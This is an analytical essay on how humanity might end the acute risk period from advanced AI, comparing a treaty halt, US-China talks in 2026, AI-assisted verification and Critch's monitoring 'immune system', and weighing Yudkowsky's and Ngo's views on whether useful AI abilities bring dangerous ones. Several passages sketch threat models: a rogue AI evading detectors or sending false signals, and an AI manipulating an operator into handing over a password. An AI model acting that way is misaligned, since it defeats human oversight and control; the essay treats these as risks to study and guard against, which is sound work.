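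MIRI's reasons have more to do with AI than with any new confidence in diplomacy. It thinks researchers are nowhere near able to give a superintelligence the right goals, and that nobody could safely use one with the wrong goals for any complex real-world task. It also rejects plans to have unaligned AIs do the alignment work. On this view, a well-meaning developer who built superintelligence first would have no more control over it than a reckless one, so racing to build it would make no sense.

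A participant in another forum discussion described a similar change of mind. This person had hoped to use an aligned AGI to emulate human brains, then have the emulated people work out how to build an AI they could fully trust. The participant had since concluded that alignment was too hard for humanity to try to survive that way, and preferred to stop AI and work on human enhancement until a later generation was better placed to try.

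Someone else in the discussion suggested seeking an agreement first and considering less consensual options only if that failed. Someone asked in reply how anyone would know it had failed before it was too late. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep an AI in reserve, because nobody would develop the AI while the halt held, and there would be no time to make it safe once the halt collapsed.

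The new position is closer to "AGI Ruin" than it seems. Through controls on chips and research, the draft agreement tries to meet the condition Yudkowsky set there for lifting the deadline, a complete worldwide stop to progress in hardware and software. In 2022, the second premise, that people couldn't stop AI, was a reason to need an AI. The same people now treat that inability as a lack of political will, which governments could correct.

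### The case against a halt

Many people who take the danger seriously still oppose a halt, including Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes a November 30, 2026 post in which he called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that people can build it safely. His company would lose heavily from a halt, which is a reason to examine his arguments closely but doesn't make them wrong. His last claim matters most, because if people can build AI safely without stopping, a halt would give up a lot for little purpose, and if they can't, it would do no good for a democracy to get there first.

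A long halt would also be fragile. If it had a 2% chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 55% chance of lasting thirty years and about a 30% chance of lasting sixty. If alignment takes several generations, the agreement would have to be far more reliable than that. Scher and colleagues admit that it might fail if a country outside it builds superintelligence or if a member does so in secret. They add that leaders who suspected a secret project might consider abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

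How much a halt would sacrifice depends on how good AI would otherwise be. The draft would mean giving up useful capabilities and the American lead in AI, hurting industry and financial markets, and risking the exposure of secrets to inspectors. Scher and colleagues reply that even a 10% chance of extinction is unacceptable. This is persuasive for a short halt, but less so for a long one. About 60 million people die each year, and 10% of everyone alive is about 800 million, or roughly thirteen years of deaths. If aligned AI could prevent every death from the day it arrived, a halt of more than thirteen years would lead to more deaths among people now living, on average, than a 10% chance of extinction. Nobody expects AI to do that much so quickly, and the comparison ignores everyone not yet born, who would never live if humanity went extinct. Still, the acceptable length of a halt depends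 on how large the risk is and how much of it the halt removes.

Governments could keep the powers a halt gives them after those powers have served their purpose. A critic in a forum debate argued that a regime able to prevent AGI permanently would have to be more stable than any state has ever been, and that people couldn't easily remove it if it turned on dissidents. The halt's proponent replied that the ban would end for any company that could prove its AI safe, and that much the same regulation would be needed even after someone had built an aligned AGI, because others could still run one without the safety measures.

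Scher and colleagues argue that freedom would be worse off without a halt, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling an aligned superintelligence, with little to stop them from ruling permanently. They suggest limiting the abuse of a halt through multilateral control, narrow powers and openness. These safeguards seem plausible for monitoring large data centres, which few people own. They are much less reassuring for tracking individual researchers, and they would fail altogether if algorithms improved so far that governments had to watch home computers.

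### What governments and companies did in 2026

The events of 2026 are better evidence about willingness than any of these arguments. The American and Chinese governments had started poorly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), they held their first high-level talks on the dangers of AI in 2023, and President Xi Jinping seemed convinced that they needed an emergency channel. But at the follow-up talks in Switzerland in 2024, Chinese officials dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as almost theoretical and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said China naturally saw any American proposal for limits as a trap. In November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, but the Trump administration at first showed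 little interest in continuing the talks.

That changed in the spring of 2026, after Anthropic unveiled Mythos, a model that was very good at breaking into computer systems. By May, officials from both countries were quietly discussing an emergency channel. In an earlier forum debate, one participant had argued that doubt about misalignment was the main obstacle to a ban. Another thought that people readily believed AI could be misaligned but doubted that it would soon be powerful. The governments' response to Mythos supports the second view, because they acted after seeing how powerful the model was.

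*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that on July 28 more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the United States for the means to slow AI if that became necessary. They did not ask the government to slow AI immediately, and the letter doesn't show what their employers would accept.

Amodei followed in September with the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* sets out his three steps:

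- AI companies should give outside evaluators continuous access, much like that of employees.
- Companies in democratic countries should coordinate their safety standards and limits.
- Governments should seek global agreements, particularly with China, that deal with the risk of secret violations.

He favoured checkpoints over an open-ended pause. Developers would need evidence that a model was safe before they could go further. In his November post he proposed laws to enforce such limits, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before companies could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. He also said Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Such a delay shows that a company will make some sacrifice for safety, but a halt might last decades.

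The American and Chinese governments set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI at the end of September, when Trump received Xi Jinping in Washington. They also agreed on a channel for reporting serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reproduces both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI, and the Chinese one uses "AI".

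*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He said the country was not going to be putting on brakes, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). On September 29 he and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks it faces no legal penalty. The companies were willing to promise publicly to be careful, but that is far easier than agreeing to stop.

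Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected modest results from the dialogue. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, said each government would first need to make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and then both would have to agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former official of the US National Security Council, thought the September summit might already have achieved nearly as much as relations allowed. He said China is close enough behind the US to believe it can catch up.

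Little had changed by the time the leaders met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Two days earlier, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither side had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. At the summit, the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

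They were more specific about war, agreeing that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said this would not affect the competition for AI supremacy, and three days before the summit the United States had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips. The forum participant who blamed doubt about misalignment had also expected this mixture, predicting that more powerful AI would increase both the fear of disaster and the desire to be first.

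Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and suspend other advanced AI development until regulators had set safety requirements. Executives who broke the law could go to prison for decades. Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in January 2027, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The bill shows that a ban has entered ordinary politics, which Yudkowsky did not expect to happen with his pivotal acts. Even if Congress passed the bill, it would bind only the United States, and MIRI says that American rules copied by a few allies would not be enough.

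None of this shows whether a halt would work if governments wanted one. In the reports of these meetings, neither the United States nor China agreed to let the other inspect its data centres, count its chips or question its researchers. Neither a refusal to try verification nor an incident hotline is evidence of whether verification would work. The year's events do weaken the claim that political positions are fixed, since two governments that could barely discuss runaway AI in 2024 were negotiating over it in 2026. But they give much less reason to think either government will accept a halt before the technology makes one harder to enforce.

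## Which cognitive work calls for AI

Governments could begin a halt with knowledge they already have, but most other ways to end the acute risk period depend on thinking that nobody has done yet. How capable an AI must be to do that thinking depends on why nobody has done it.

### Four things an AI could add

An AI could add at least four things to a pivotal process:

- *insight* beyond any person, such as a design for a microscopic machine that no engineer would ever have worked out
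- *labour* of ordinary quality, such as reading the maintenance logs of ten thousand data centres when there are only enough inspectors for fifty
- *speed*, such as designing a tamper-proof chip in a month when a good team would need four years
- *confidential checking*, such as comparing records that two rival governments refuse to show each other

Confidential checking is the least familiar of these tasks. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit training runs, but neither would let the other's inspectors read its computer logs, because the logs also reveal military work. The two governments could examine an AI program together, load it onto a sealed machine, and give it both sets of logs. The program would report only whether each side had kept to the limit, and the governments would then wipe the machine. A human inspector couldn't do this job, because the inspector would remember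 what was in the logs.

The thinking involved is no harder than an auditor's. If the question is simple enough, such as whether two totals match, cryptographers can answer it without AI. An AI is useful when the check takes some judgement, such as deciding whether a log describes a weather forecast or the training of a language model. Both governments would still have to trust the machine and the program, and a hidden flaw in either could leak secrets or hide cheating.

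Only insight directly requires an AI that surpasses people. One test of whether a task needs insight is whether a good team could finish it with enough time and staff. The work of the fifty copied researchers in Arbital's example wouldn't need insight of this kind, since they would be no cleverer than the people they were copied from.

The distinction between labour and insight is less clear in extreme cases. A theory that would take a good team three hundred years to find would look superhuman to everyone alive today, even if each step was within human ability. So an AI that supplies enough speed and labour might have much the same effect as one that supplies insight. But operators can choose how much speed and labour to use, and they can direct them at one task.

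### When time is what's missing

Yudkowsky concedes that people could solve alignment with a century and unlimited retries, which implies that they could come up with all the necessary ideas and mostly lack time.

Yudkowsky illustrates this with the history of neural networks, which are built from many simple units that each apply a function to their input. For decades, most researchers used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that passes the training signal back poorly through many layers of units. Eventually they switched to the ReLU, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. The ReLU is very simple and works much better, but researchers took decades to discover it, test it and adopt it widely. Yudkowsky thinks the methods that would align a superintelligence may be just as simple once somebody knows them.

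A fast AI, like a long halt, could provide a century's worth of time but not the chance to retry after a failure. That matters less for the other work in a pivotal process. If engineers design a monitoring chip and someone finds a way to fool it, they can usually fix the design and try again, so they may lack only time.

How much time an AI saves depends mainly on how much of the work it can't speed up. Suppose a programme would take 100 years at human pace, and an AI can do part of it 50 times faster. If a share *s* of the work stays at human pace, that share takes 100*s* years and the rest takes 100(1 − *s*)/50 years, for a total of 2 + 98*s* years.

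The programme takes 21.6 years if 20% of the work stays at human pace, and 6.9 years if 5% does. To meet a three-year deadline, people would have to hand the AI all but about 1% of the work. That would leave them one year in total for all the experiments, meetings, inspections and decisions that the AI can't do.

A faster AI would barely help. If 20% of the work is done at human pace, even an infinitely fast AI would leave 20 years of work, whereas halving the human share to 10% would cut the total to 11.8 years. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program would run with extra processors.

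The example assumes a fixed human share, but people can sometimes shrink it by hiring more staff or doing several steps at once. An AI can also increase it if it produces drafts faster than people can check them.

A short deadline can also make a task require better judgement than people have, even if they could eventually finish it without AI. Suppose engineers need a thousand experiments to develop a machine, each experiment takes a week, and each depends on the one before. The work will take them about 19 years. An AI that planned every experiment in a second would save almost no time, because each experiment would still take a week. To finish in three years, the AI would have to succeed with about 150 experiments, and so learn much more from each one than the engineers would.

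Yudkowsky thinks an AI much smarter than people could learn from much less evidence than they need. He also points out that nobody could feasibly train an AI for nanotechnology by letting it fail at nanotechnology a million times. So for tasks that depend on slow or costly experiments, asking for speed may amount to asking for insight. But more computing power can speed up tasks that consist mostly of reading, calculating or writing code.

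### How much AI speeds up real work

The best measurements of this come from software development, where AI tools have spread furthest. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who took up an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week one year earlier. Comparing developers within the same year would have been misleading, because many who seemed not to use AI were probably using it privately.

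One study followed three generations of AI coding tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work on a task alone. With all three, developers made 180% more commits, the small bundles in which programmers record their changes. But they worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases, the packaged versions that other people can use.

Suppose a monitoring programme needed as many releases as its developers would normally produce in ten years. If releases had risen as much as commits, the developers would finish in about 3.6 years. With the smaller increase in releases that Demirer and colleagues found, they would need about 7.7 years.

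AI agents that work alongside the developer raised lines of code by 741%, but raised pull requests (finished changes submitted for review) by only 65% and releases by only 20%. The gains shrink at each stage because people still have to review the code, combine it with everyone else's and decide when it is ready.

Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. At zero, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes, and at high values either can replace the other.

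To see what an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 means, suppose finished software depends equally on code and human review. If *c* and *r* are the amounts of each relative to today, then output relative to today is (½*c*⁻³ + ½*r*⁻³)^(−1/3). Doubling the code without adding review gives about 21% more finished software, and even unlimited code gives only about 26% more.

Bottlenecks remained after the software was finished. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't increase. The extra apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data can't separate these explanations.

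These findings don't set a permanent limit on what AI can do. Eastwood explains in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* that the researchers didn't calculate any effect on releases for the most autonomous agents, because those agents can't release software on their own. If companies let them, releases might rise much faster. The study also leaves out software that firms write for their own use, and it measures quality only indirectly.

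Still, the people running a pivotal process would have good reasons to keep more human review than an app developer does. The developer can replace a faulty update the next day, but a government that installs faulty monitoring software in every data centre may not discover the fault until somebody has exploited it to hide a dangerous training run.

AI research is another useful comparison because its pace also helps set the deadline. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) asks when AI progress would become self-sustaining, meaning it would keep speeding up without any more human researchers or chips. Better models help researchers find more efficient algorithms, which lead to better models. The answer depends on whether each round produces enough improvement to make the next one faster.

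By one rough estimate, research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling every year. This suggests that research effort has to grow as fast as efficiency just to keep progress steady, because improvements get harder to find. Making algorithms about 15% more efficient raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a common measure of AI ability, by an estimated one point. So progress sustains itself only if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

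To estimate how much each point adds to productivity, Cunningham and colleagues used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive. The company's models had gained 16 points since February 2025, when AI seemed to give engineers little or no benefit. That works out to about 9% a point, well below 15%, and the researchers think the engineers very probably overestimated. But 9% is an average for the whole period, and the researchers think the effect is growing.

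A shortage of data or computing power could hold the loop back. Computing power for experiments is a particular concern, since they took about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, by one estimate. The loop may also depend on people for what researchers call taste, the judgement about which ideas are worth trying. That dependence may already be shrinking. In Anthropic's comparison of research decisions, its model Claude Mythos Preview made a better choice than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for its 2025 models.

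AI may also help with only one part of the work, which would produce what Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power. If AI reduces the computing power needed for one of them to almost nothing, training takes about half as much as before, and then the gains stop until AI can improve the other process too.

It is uncertain how firmly these obstacles will hold. In a note for METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, two of the economists called their own estimates very loose and said they couldn't rule out a long, rapid acceleration. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) found that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. In one of their simulations, AI does all software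 research and 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes explosive within six years. For the 100-year programme, this would mean that the human share kept shrinking while the work was under way. That is possible, but the simulation assumes that AI can do all the software research, and the GitHub study gives some reason to doubt that people will hand over the later stages quickly.

If AI speeds up research, it will also bring the deadline closer. Suppose a pivotal process would take six years, and someone would build a catastrophic AI in four. If AI doubles the pace of both, the process takes three years and the catastrophic AI takes two, so the process still finishes too late. AI helps people meet the deadline only if it speeds up the process more than it speeds up dangerous development, or if an agreement has already stopped that development.

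Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as when it tries to make a model run faster. A developer can time the new version in minutes. Nobody can check so quickly whether an inspection regime would catch a determined cheat, so AI may speed up work on building better models before it speeds up work on controlling them.

### Comparing the candidates

The table applies these distinctions to five things that people have proposed as pivotal or as part of a pivotal process. Nobody has completed any of them, so the times are guesses.

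| Candidate | What work is missing | Could people do it, and how fast? | How capable the AI must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanosystems that disable GPUs | Designing tiny machines that copy themselves, find GPUs and keep working in the open | Perhaps, after decades of experiments | Well beyond the best engineers |
| Emulations of human brains | Scanning a brain, finding out which details matter, and running a faithful copy | Perhaps, after decades of research | Beyond the best neuroscientists, if it must be quick |
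| Hardened software and monitoring | Replacing insecure systems, and telling a rogue AI from normal activity | The replacement, yes, over many years; nobody knows how to do the detection | As good as a security engineer for most of it; perhaps as good as the rogue AI for detection |
| Verification of a treaty | Reading records, designing secure chips and checking secret data | Yes; some of it now, and the chips in several years | As good as a competent auditor or engineer |
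| Better public reasoning | Explaining evidence and checking claims for millions of people | Yes, but there are too few experts to do it for everyone | As good as a careful science writer |

Designing nanosystems comes closest to needing insight. The machines would have to recognise a GPU inside a locked building, ignore every other kind of chip, and survive weather that nobody could fully reproduce in a laboratory. Yudkowsky notes that nobody would get a thousand failed tries at destroying the world's GPUs, because people would notice. The designers would therefore lack both time and retries, so the AI would have to predict correctly how its machines would behave in untested conditions.

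Building brain emulations quickly would probably take an AI that surpasses the best neuroscientists. Once built, the emulations would supply only labour and speed, because each would be as clever as the person it copied. An emulated researcher could make great progress on a proof but very little on a new drug, because laboratory tests would take as long as they do now. At 10,000 times normal speed, the researcher would experience a one-day test as a wait of about 27 years.

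Bensinger wanted emulated people to do the monitoring, but many ordinary AI systems seem able to do it as inspectors, and they would be much easier to build than emulations. The emulations' one advantage is that people have long experience of judging human motives and almost none of judging an AI's. Under his plan, people would therefore use a dangerous AI to obtain workers they already know how to trust. For the monitoring itself, people lack a trustworthy inspector, and a cleverer one wouldn't necessarily help.

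Verifying a treaty needs labour, speed and confidential checking, but little or no insight that people lack. AI systems could read the logs, power bills and shipping records of thousands of sites. They could also help engineers design chips that report how their owners use them. Suppose people would need four years to design the chips and another three to test, manufacture and install them. An AI that did the design work 50 times faster would cut the total from seven years to about 3.1, almost all of it spent on testing, manufacturing and installation.

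One alignment researcher who often disagrees with Yudkowsky wants to use AI to help laboratories design, negotiate and enforce agreements that reduce the risk from unaligned AI. Whether governments would sign such agreements is a separate question.

Even if governments sign an agreement, an AI can't read the logs of a data centre that nobody knows about. A government that wants to cheat can also use AI, perhaps to forge records that would fool an ordinary auditor. The inspectors' AI would then have to improve as the forgers did. But inspectors can also rely on physical evidence that a forged log doesn't change, such as how much electricity a building draws or how much heat comes off its roof.

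Of the kinds of cognitive work that could help, improving public reasoning requires the least capable AI, since current models can already explain evidence and check many claims. Yudkowsky was surely right that an AI arguing on Twitter wouldn't stop a careless laboratory by itself. In a pivotal process, the AI would only need to do something smaller, such as persuade legislators to support inspections that others had designed.

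Even this may be hard, because people may already have more good arguments than they read. Developers supplied many more apps to the app marketplaces without an increase in use, and something similar could happen with explanations. The American and Chinese response to Mythos suggests that a demonstration may persuade governments more than many clear essays would.

### Critch's immune system and its hardest part

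Critch's "AI immune system" has two parts, hardened software and monitoring. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he imagined a much more secure internet, down to every satellite and household device. He also imagined a network of electromagnetic pulse emitters that would shut down any equipment that appeared to be running a rogue AI. For example, some states and companies would design and build the emitters, and others would install them in their own territory.

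Critch knew that the proposal needed much more detail. He asked readers to assume it would be pivotal so he could focus on who should carry it out. He argued that a laboratory acting alone would cause fear and distrust, and that it would also risk theft. If its staff were willing to break laws and cross borders for the greater good, its chief executive might worry that one of them would steal a copy of the AGI to pursue a different idea of the greater good.

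These are good reasons to think that a shared effort would be less dangerous to attempt, but they don't show that the work itself would be any easier. Yudkowsky's reply concentrated on the difficulty of the work. Besides asking who would enforce the system, he asked what "way more secure" meant, and whether Critch imagined that superhuman AGIs had rewritten the world's software so that nobody could break in, even by exploiting flaws in the hardware. He gave the example of Rowhammer, an attack in which a program reads the same memory cells over and over until the electrical disturbance changes data stored nearby, which can make even logically perfect software fail.

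A commenter who knew about hardware thought the danger of Rowhammer was exaggerated. To use it, attackers have to know the exact hardware and software, run their own code on the machine, and keep it going for minutes or days without crashing anything. Engineers can prevent this by storing a device's code in memory that nobody can rewrite, restricting what the device accepts from outside, and having three separate computers vote on every result. They already take such precautions in satellites, where radiation constantly changes stored data. On this view, people know how to build devices that are effectively impossible to hack without the help of a superhuman AGI.

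If the commenter is right, hardening the emitters wouldn't take insight. Hardening the rest of the internet would mostly take labour and money, because people would have to replace billions of cheap devices whose owners care more about speed and convenience than security.

Another participant replied that detection is different because it requires watching an enormous number of computers and deciding which are running a rogue AI. People can't watch that many, so computers would have to do most of it. Those computers would take in data from machines that might already be compromised, process it in complicated ways, and receive regular updates as their makers learned more. A machine that accepts new instructions from its makers might also accept them from an attacker. Engineers could build a tic-tac-toe machine that nobody could hack without opening it up, but a detector would be far more complicated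 and would have to accept data and updates from outside.

The hardware expert answered that nobody could judge a system's security without a description of it. What would a rogue AI look like from outside, and how would the detector distinguish it from a human hacker, an intelligence agency or a security researcher running a test? These questions support Yudkowsky's demand for specifics, even though the expert disagreed with him about Rowhammer. Until someone answers them, we can't say how capable the immune system's AI would need to be.

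False alarms and delays would both be dangerous. If the system monitored five billion devices and wrongly flagged one in a million each year, it would destroy 5,000 harmless machines annually, some of them perhaps in hospitals. The expert suspected that a non-nuclear emitter would need an explosive charge, so firing one at a computer in another country would look much like a missile strike. If the system acted too slowly, a rogue AI could move to shielded computers or send back a false signal that the emitters had fired.

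Dividing the work among many institutions doesn't solve the problem of detection. If forty countries share the job of installing emitters, each has less to install, but somebody still has to work out how to recognise a rogue AI before the others can copy the method. The AI therefore has to be good enough for the hardest part that people can't do themselves, however many other parts there are.

It might even make failure more likely. Suppose ten countries each run their own detector, and each has a 95% chance of working. If the detectors fail independently, the chance that all ten work is about 60%. A rogue AI may need only one country where it can run undisturbed. One shared detector would avoid that problem, but a single flaw in it would leave every country exposed.

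A task that is hard because of its size can be divided among weaker workers, including weaker AIs. If a program is too long for any one person to check, for example, reviewers can check it in sections, provided they also check how the sections work together. But dividing a task may achieve nothing if it is hard because nobody has had the right idea.

Spreading the work can also help because more participants bring powers that a single laboratory doesn't have. A laboratory acting alone might have to detect a rogue AI from its internet traffic. Governments acting together could instead track the chips, as MIRI's draft agreement proposes. This would replace the hardest part of Critch's plan with a job that inspectors already know how to do, and an AI helping them would need an auditor's skills. However, the governments that control the chip factories and the largest data centres would have to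 agree to the tracking.

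## Whether useful ability brings dangerous ability with it

Yudkowsky's fourth premise is that an AI able to do the necessary work can also cause a catastrophe. Whether that is true depends on which abilities an AI gains together in training. If learning to audit data centres also taught an AI to break into them, using it would be risky, even though auditing sounds much safer than designing self-copying machines.

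### Red cars and blue cars

An AI that learns to drive using only red cars will also be able to drive blue ones, because steering, braking and watching for pedestrians don't depend on the car's color. Yudkowsky used this example in his September 2021 conversation with Ngo and again in "AGI Ruin". There he drew the general rule that the best and most easily found methods for solving the problems people want solved also work on problems they would rather the AI didn't solve.

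Developers don't write an AI's methods themselves, so they can't simply choose different ones. They use gradient descent, which means running the AI on many examples and repeatedly making small changes to its internal numbers that improve the results. Yudkowsky told Ngo that some hard problems contain many smaller ones, and that this process will probably find one set of patterns that helps with all of them before it finds a separate solution for each. For instance, an AI that learns to manage a building site has to deal with late deliveries, bad weather and quarrelling contractors. Planning ahead helps with all of these, and would also help in committing a burglary.

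Yudkowsky offered humans as evidence. Natural selection favoured ancestors who were good at chipping handaxes and outwitting one another, and the same genes later enabled people to build nuclear power stations. People have a part of the brain for vision but none for designing cars. Yudkowsky had once argued about this with the economist Robin Hanson, who, by Yudkowsky's account, expected AI to need separate training in each field. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained to predict text, later managed many kinds of task with one simple design, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his view.

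"AGI Ruin" also argues that an AI can't learn nanotechnology by repeated failure, so it would have to learn on safe problems that need few resources and apply the skill to an unfamiliar one that needs many. If the skill carries over to nanotechnology, developers have little reason to expect that it won't also carry over to hacking or deception. The argument is much weaker for a task such as reading maintenance logs, because developers can supply as many practice logs as they like and mark every answer.

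All of this is about what an AI could do. To cause a catastrophe, it needs three things:

- *ability*, meaning that it would succeed if it tried
- *disposition*, meaning that it tends to try
- *a chance*, meaning that it can reach whatever it needs to succeed

A locksmith can burgle most of the houses in town but is usually not disposed to, and a locksmith in prison has no opportunity to. Yudkowsky also separates ability from disposition. He told Ngo that developers could perhaps ask for a system that is able to drive blue cars while refusing to, but that they can't expect a system that drives red cars very well to be unable to drive blue ones just because nobody taught it to.

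Ability, disposition and access to the means aren't independent, though. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that an AI has a dangerous ability, a 20% chance that it is disposed to use it, and a 10% chance that it can reach the means. Multiplying these gives a risk of 1.8%. But an AI with both the ability and the disposition might gain access to the means itself, perhaps by talking an operator into giving it a password. If it would succeed half the time, the risk is 9%.

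Yudkowsky is predicting what hurried developers will build first, not claiming that abilities must always come together. He agreed that someone could in principle build an AI that drives only red cars, but he expects the first good red-car driver that training produces to drive blue cars as well.

### From proofs to running a company

Ngo and Yudkowsky compared tasks that make increasing demands on an AI: proving theorems, finding patterns in data that others have collected, doing experiments, and running a company. They agreed that proving theorems was the safest but disagreed about how quickly the danger rises as the tasks become more demanding.

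A theorem prover works on symbols, and a computer can check its proofs. Yudkowsky thought developers could plausibly build one that surpassed people without being *agentic*, meaning able and disposed to pursue goals in the world over many steps. It would still need a way to choose which small theorems to prove on the way to large ones, as mathematicians do. An outer program could steer that search without needing to reflect on itself, as in AlphaZero, the DeepMind system that taught itself chess and Go.

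He thought the level of ability mattered even for an AI trained only in subjects like mathematics. One as generally intelligent as a "village idiot" would probably not destroy the world, but he was more worried about one at Einstein's level.

Yudkowsky asked Ngo to guess why he thought solving scientific problems was much more dangerous than proving theorems, and between them they named three reasons:

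- **People must judge the results.** A computer can check a proof line by line, but a scientist has to read a theory and find it convincing.
- **The AI must form hypotheses about the real world.** It therefore has to model that world, which contains its operators and the AI itself.
- **The AI must plan experiments.** It has to search for actions whose results would show which hypothesis is true.

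An AI investigating a crop disease has to think of possible causes, such as a fungus or a soil problem, choose which fields to treat so that the harvest shows which cause is right, and persuade farmers to act on its report. None of this is harmful, but the same skills would help an AI work out how a building is secured, test which doors have alarms, and persuade a guard to let someone in.

An AI that does science may be less dangerous if it only analyzes results and doesn't run the experiments. Ngo gave the example of an AI that receives a file of results from the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that it neither built nor ran. Yudkowsky agreed that this was a real reduction in danger, and considered it more dangerous than mathematics but perhaps less dangerous than active science. He warned that training might still produce an AI able to plan experiments, if planning was a simple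 way to solve the problems it was given. He also knew of no pivotal act that required only the ability to analyze existing results.

A pivotal process can use an AI that looks for patterns in data other people collected, such as one that reads maintenance logs for treaty inspectors. If the inspectors also want it to invent surprise tests that would expose cheating, they are asking for something closer to active science, because the AI must work out how a cheater would respond.

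AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, also learned from other people's measurements. Ngo asked how its work differed from designing nanotechnology, and Yudkowsky thought this might be a central question between them. If the two tasks differed only in size, he said, people could perhaps use a third version of AlphaFold to design nanomachines safely. In a later conversation with Ngo, he explained why he thought they differed in kind. The inventor of nanotechnology would have to abandon old generalisations, find new ways to represent the questions, work out which questions to ask, and plan how to answer them. AlphaFold, he said, has neither the concepts this requires nor any means of inventing them. He asked why an AI that could do all this would fail to notice that the world contains people, or that it contains the AI itself.

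He considered an AI that designs nanomachines as a beaver builds dams, through specialised skills that don't extend to anything else. He thought someone might be able to build one, but that it wouldn't happen by default. Such skills are usually narrow in animals. Iron claws would be very useful to a predator, but no animal has evolved to smelt iron.

Ngo said that a chief executive needs more than a scientist does, including coherence over long periods, long-term memory, motivation, and awareness of one's own thinking. He thought an AI could have a little ability to reason about how to affect the world, and that a good scientist needed much less of this ability than an executive. Yudkowsky replied that the amount mattered less than the underlying abilities. He said that asking people in the sixteenth century for one mRNA vaccine isn't very different from asking them for a million.

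Persuasion is harder to classify as safe or dangerous. Ngo suggested that an AI could supply arguments or demonstrations convincing enough to make world leaders slow AI down. Yudkowsky called this superhuman manipulation and thought it just about the worst field in which to try to align an AI. He is right about an AI that searches for whatever words will make a president agree. But people can check a demonstration, and the American and Chinese governments started talking after Mythos without any superhuman persuasion.

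### Ngo's case for understanding without ambition

Ngo set out his own view later that September. AI had already solved several problems that people once thought would take general intelligence. It had solved chess with methods that are essentially useless for real-world tasks, and had then mastered Go, two complex video games and protein folding without becoming good at much else. He expected this pattern to continue until AI surpassed people at proving theorems, programming, many other office jobs and many kinds of science.

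Ngo thought an AI could have understanding without agency, because people train it to predict without training it to pursue goals. GPT-3 could do several reasoning tasks while barely being agentic. Ngo said he would have been much less optimistic if developers had needed to train AIs to act in complicated environments before the AIs could reason.

Humans both understand the world and try to control it, and Ngo attributed this largely to how they evolved. Their ancestors had to survive in harsh surroundings and gained from having power over the rest of the tribe, but they had no comparable history of doing science. So he expected it to be much easier to build an AI as good as Einstein at science than one equally good at taking over the world.

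He also raised what he called the genomic bottleneck. Genes can't carry everything that parents have learned, so every child has to learn about the world anew, which favours flexible learners with drives of their own. But a company can copy an AI's knowledge into the next version. Yudkowsky accepted this difference. One reader of the conversation doubted it, because most of the human genome is junk, which suggests that evolution had room to pass on more if that would have helped.

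Yudkowsky accepted much of what Ngo said about evolution, but not the conclusion. He said that removing five reasons why something would go wrong doesn't help much if two harder ones remain. He also doubted that great scientific ability would stay confined to science. The great mathematician John von Neumann had opinions about politics and helped develop the theory of how to make consistent choices. His example proves little, though, because he had the same evolved drives as everybody else, and Ngo thinks an AI could lack those drives.

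Ngo bases much of his argument on chimpanzees, whose brains are very similar to human brains. Because the two species separated recently, he doubts that humans acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking. He attributes the gap in ability between the species to humans' larger brains, small adaptations that help them learn from one another, and a rich culture to learn from. If he is right, chimpanzees have a fair amount of general intelligence that nothing has directed at science. Similarly, he thought an AI trained only to answer questions might answer them as well as a person and still have great difficulty acting in the world.

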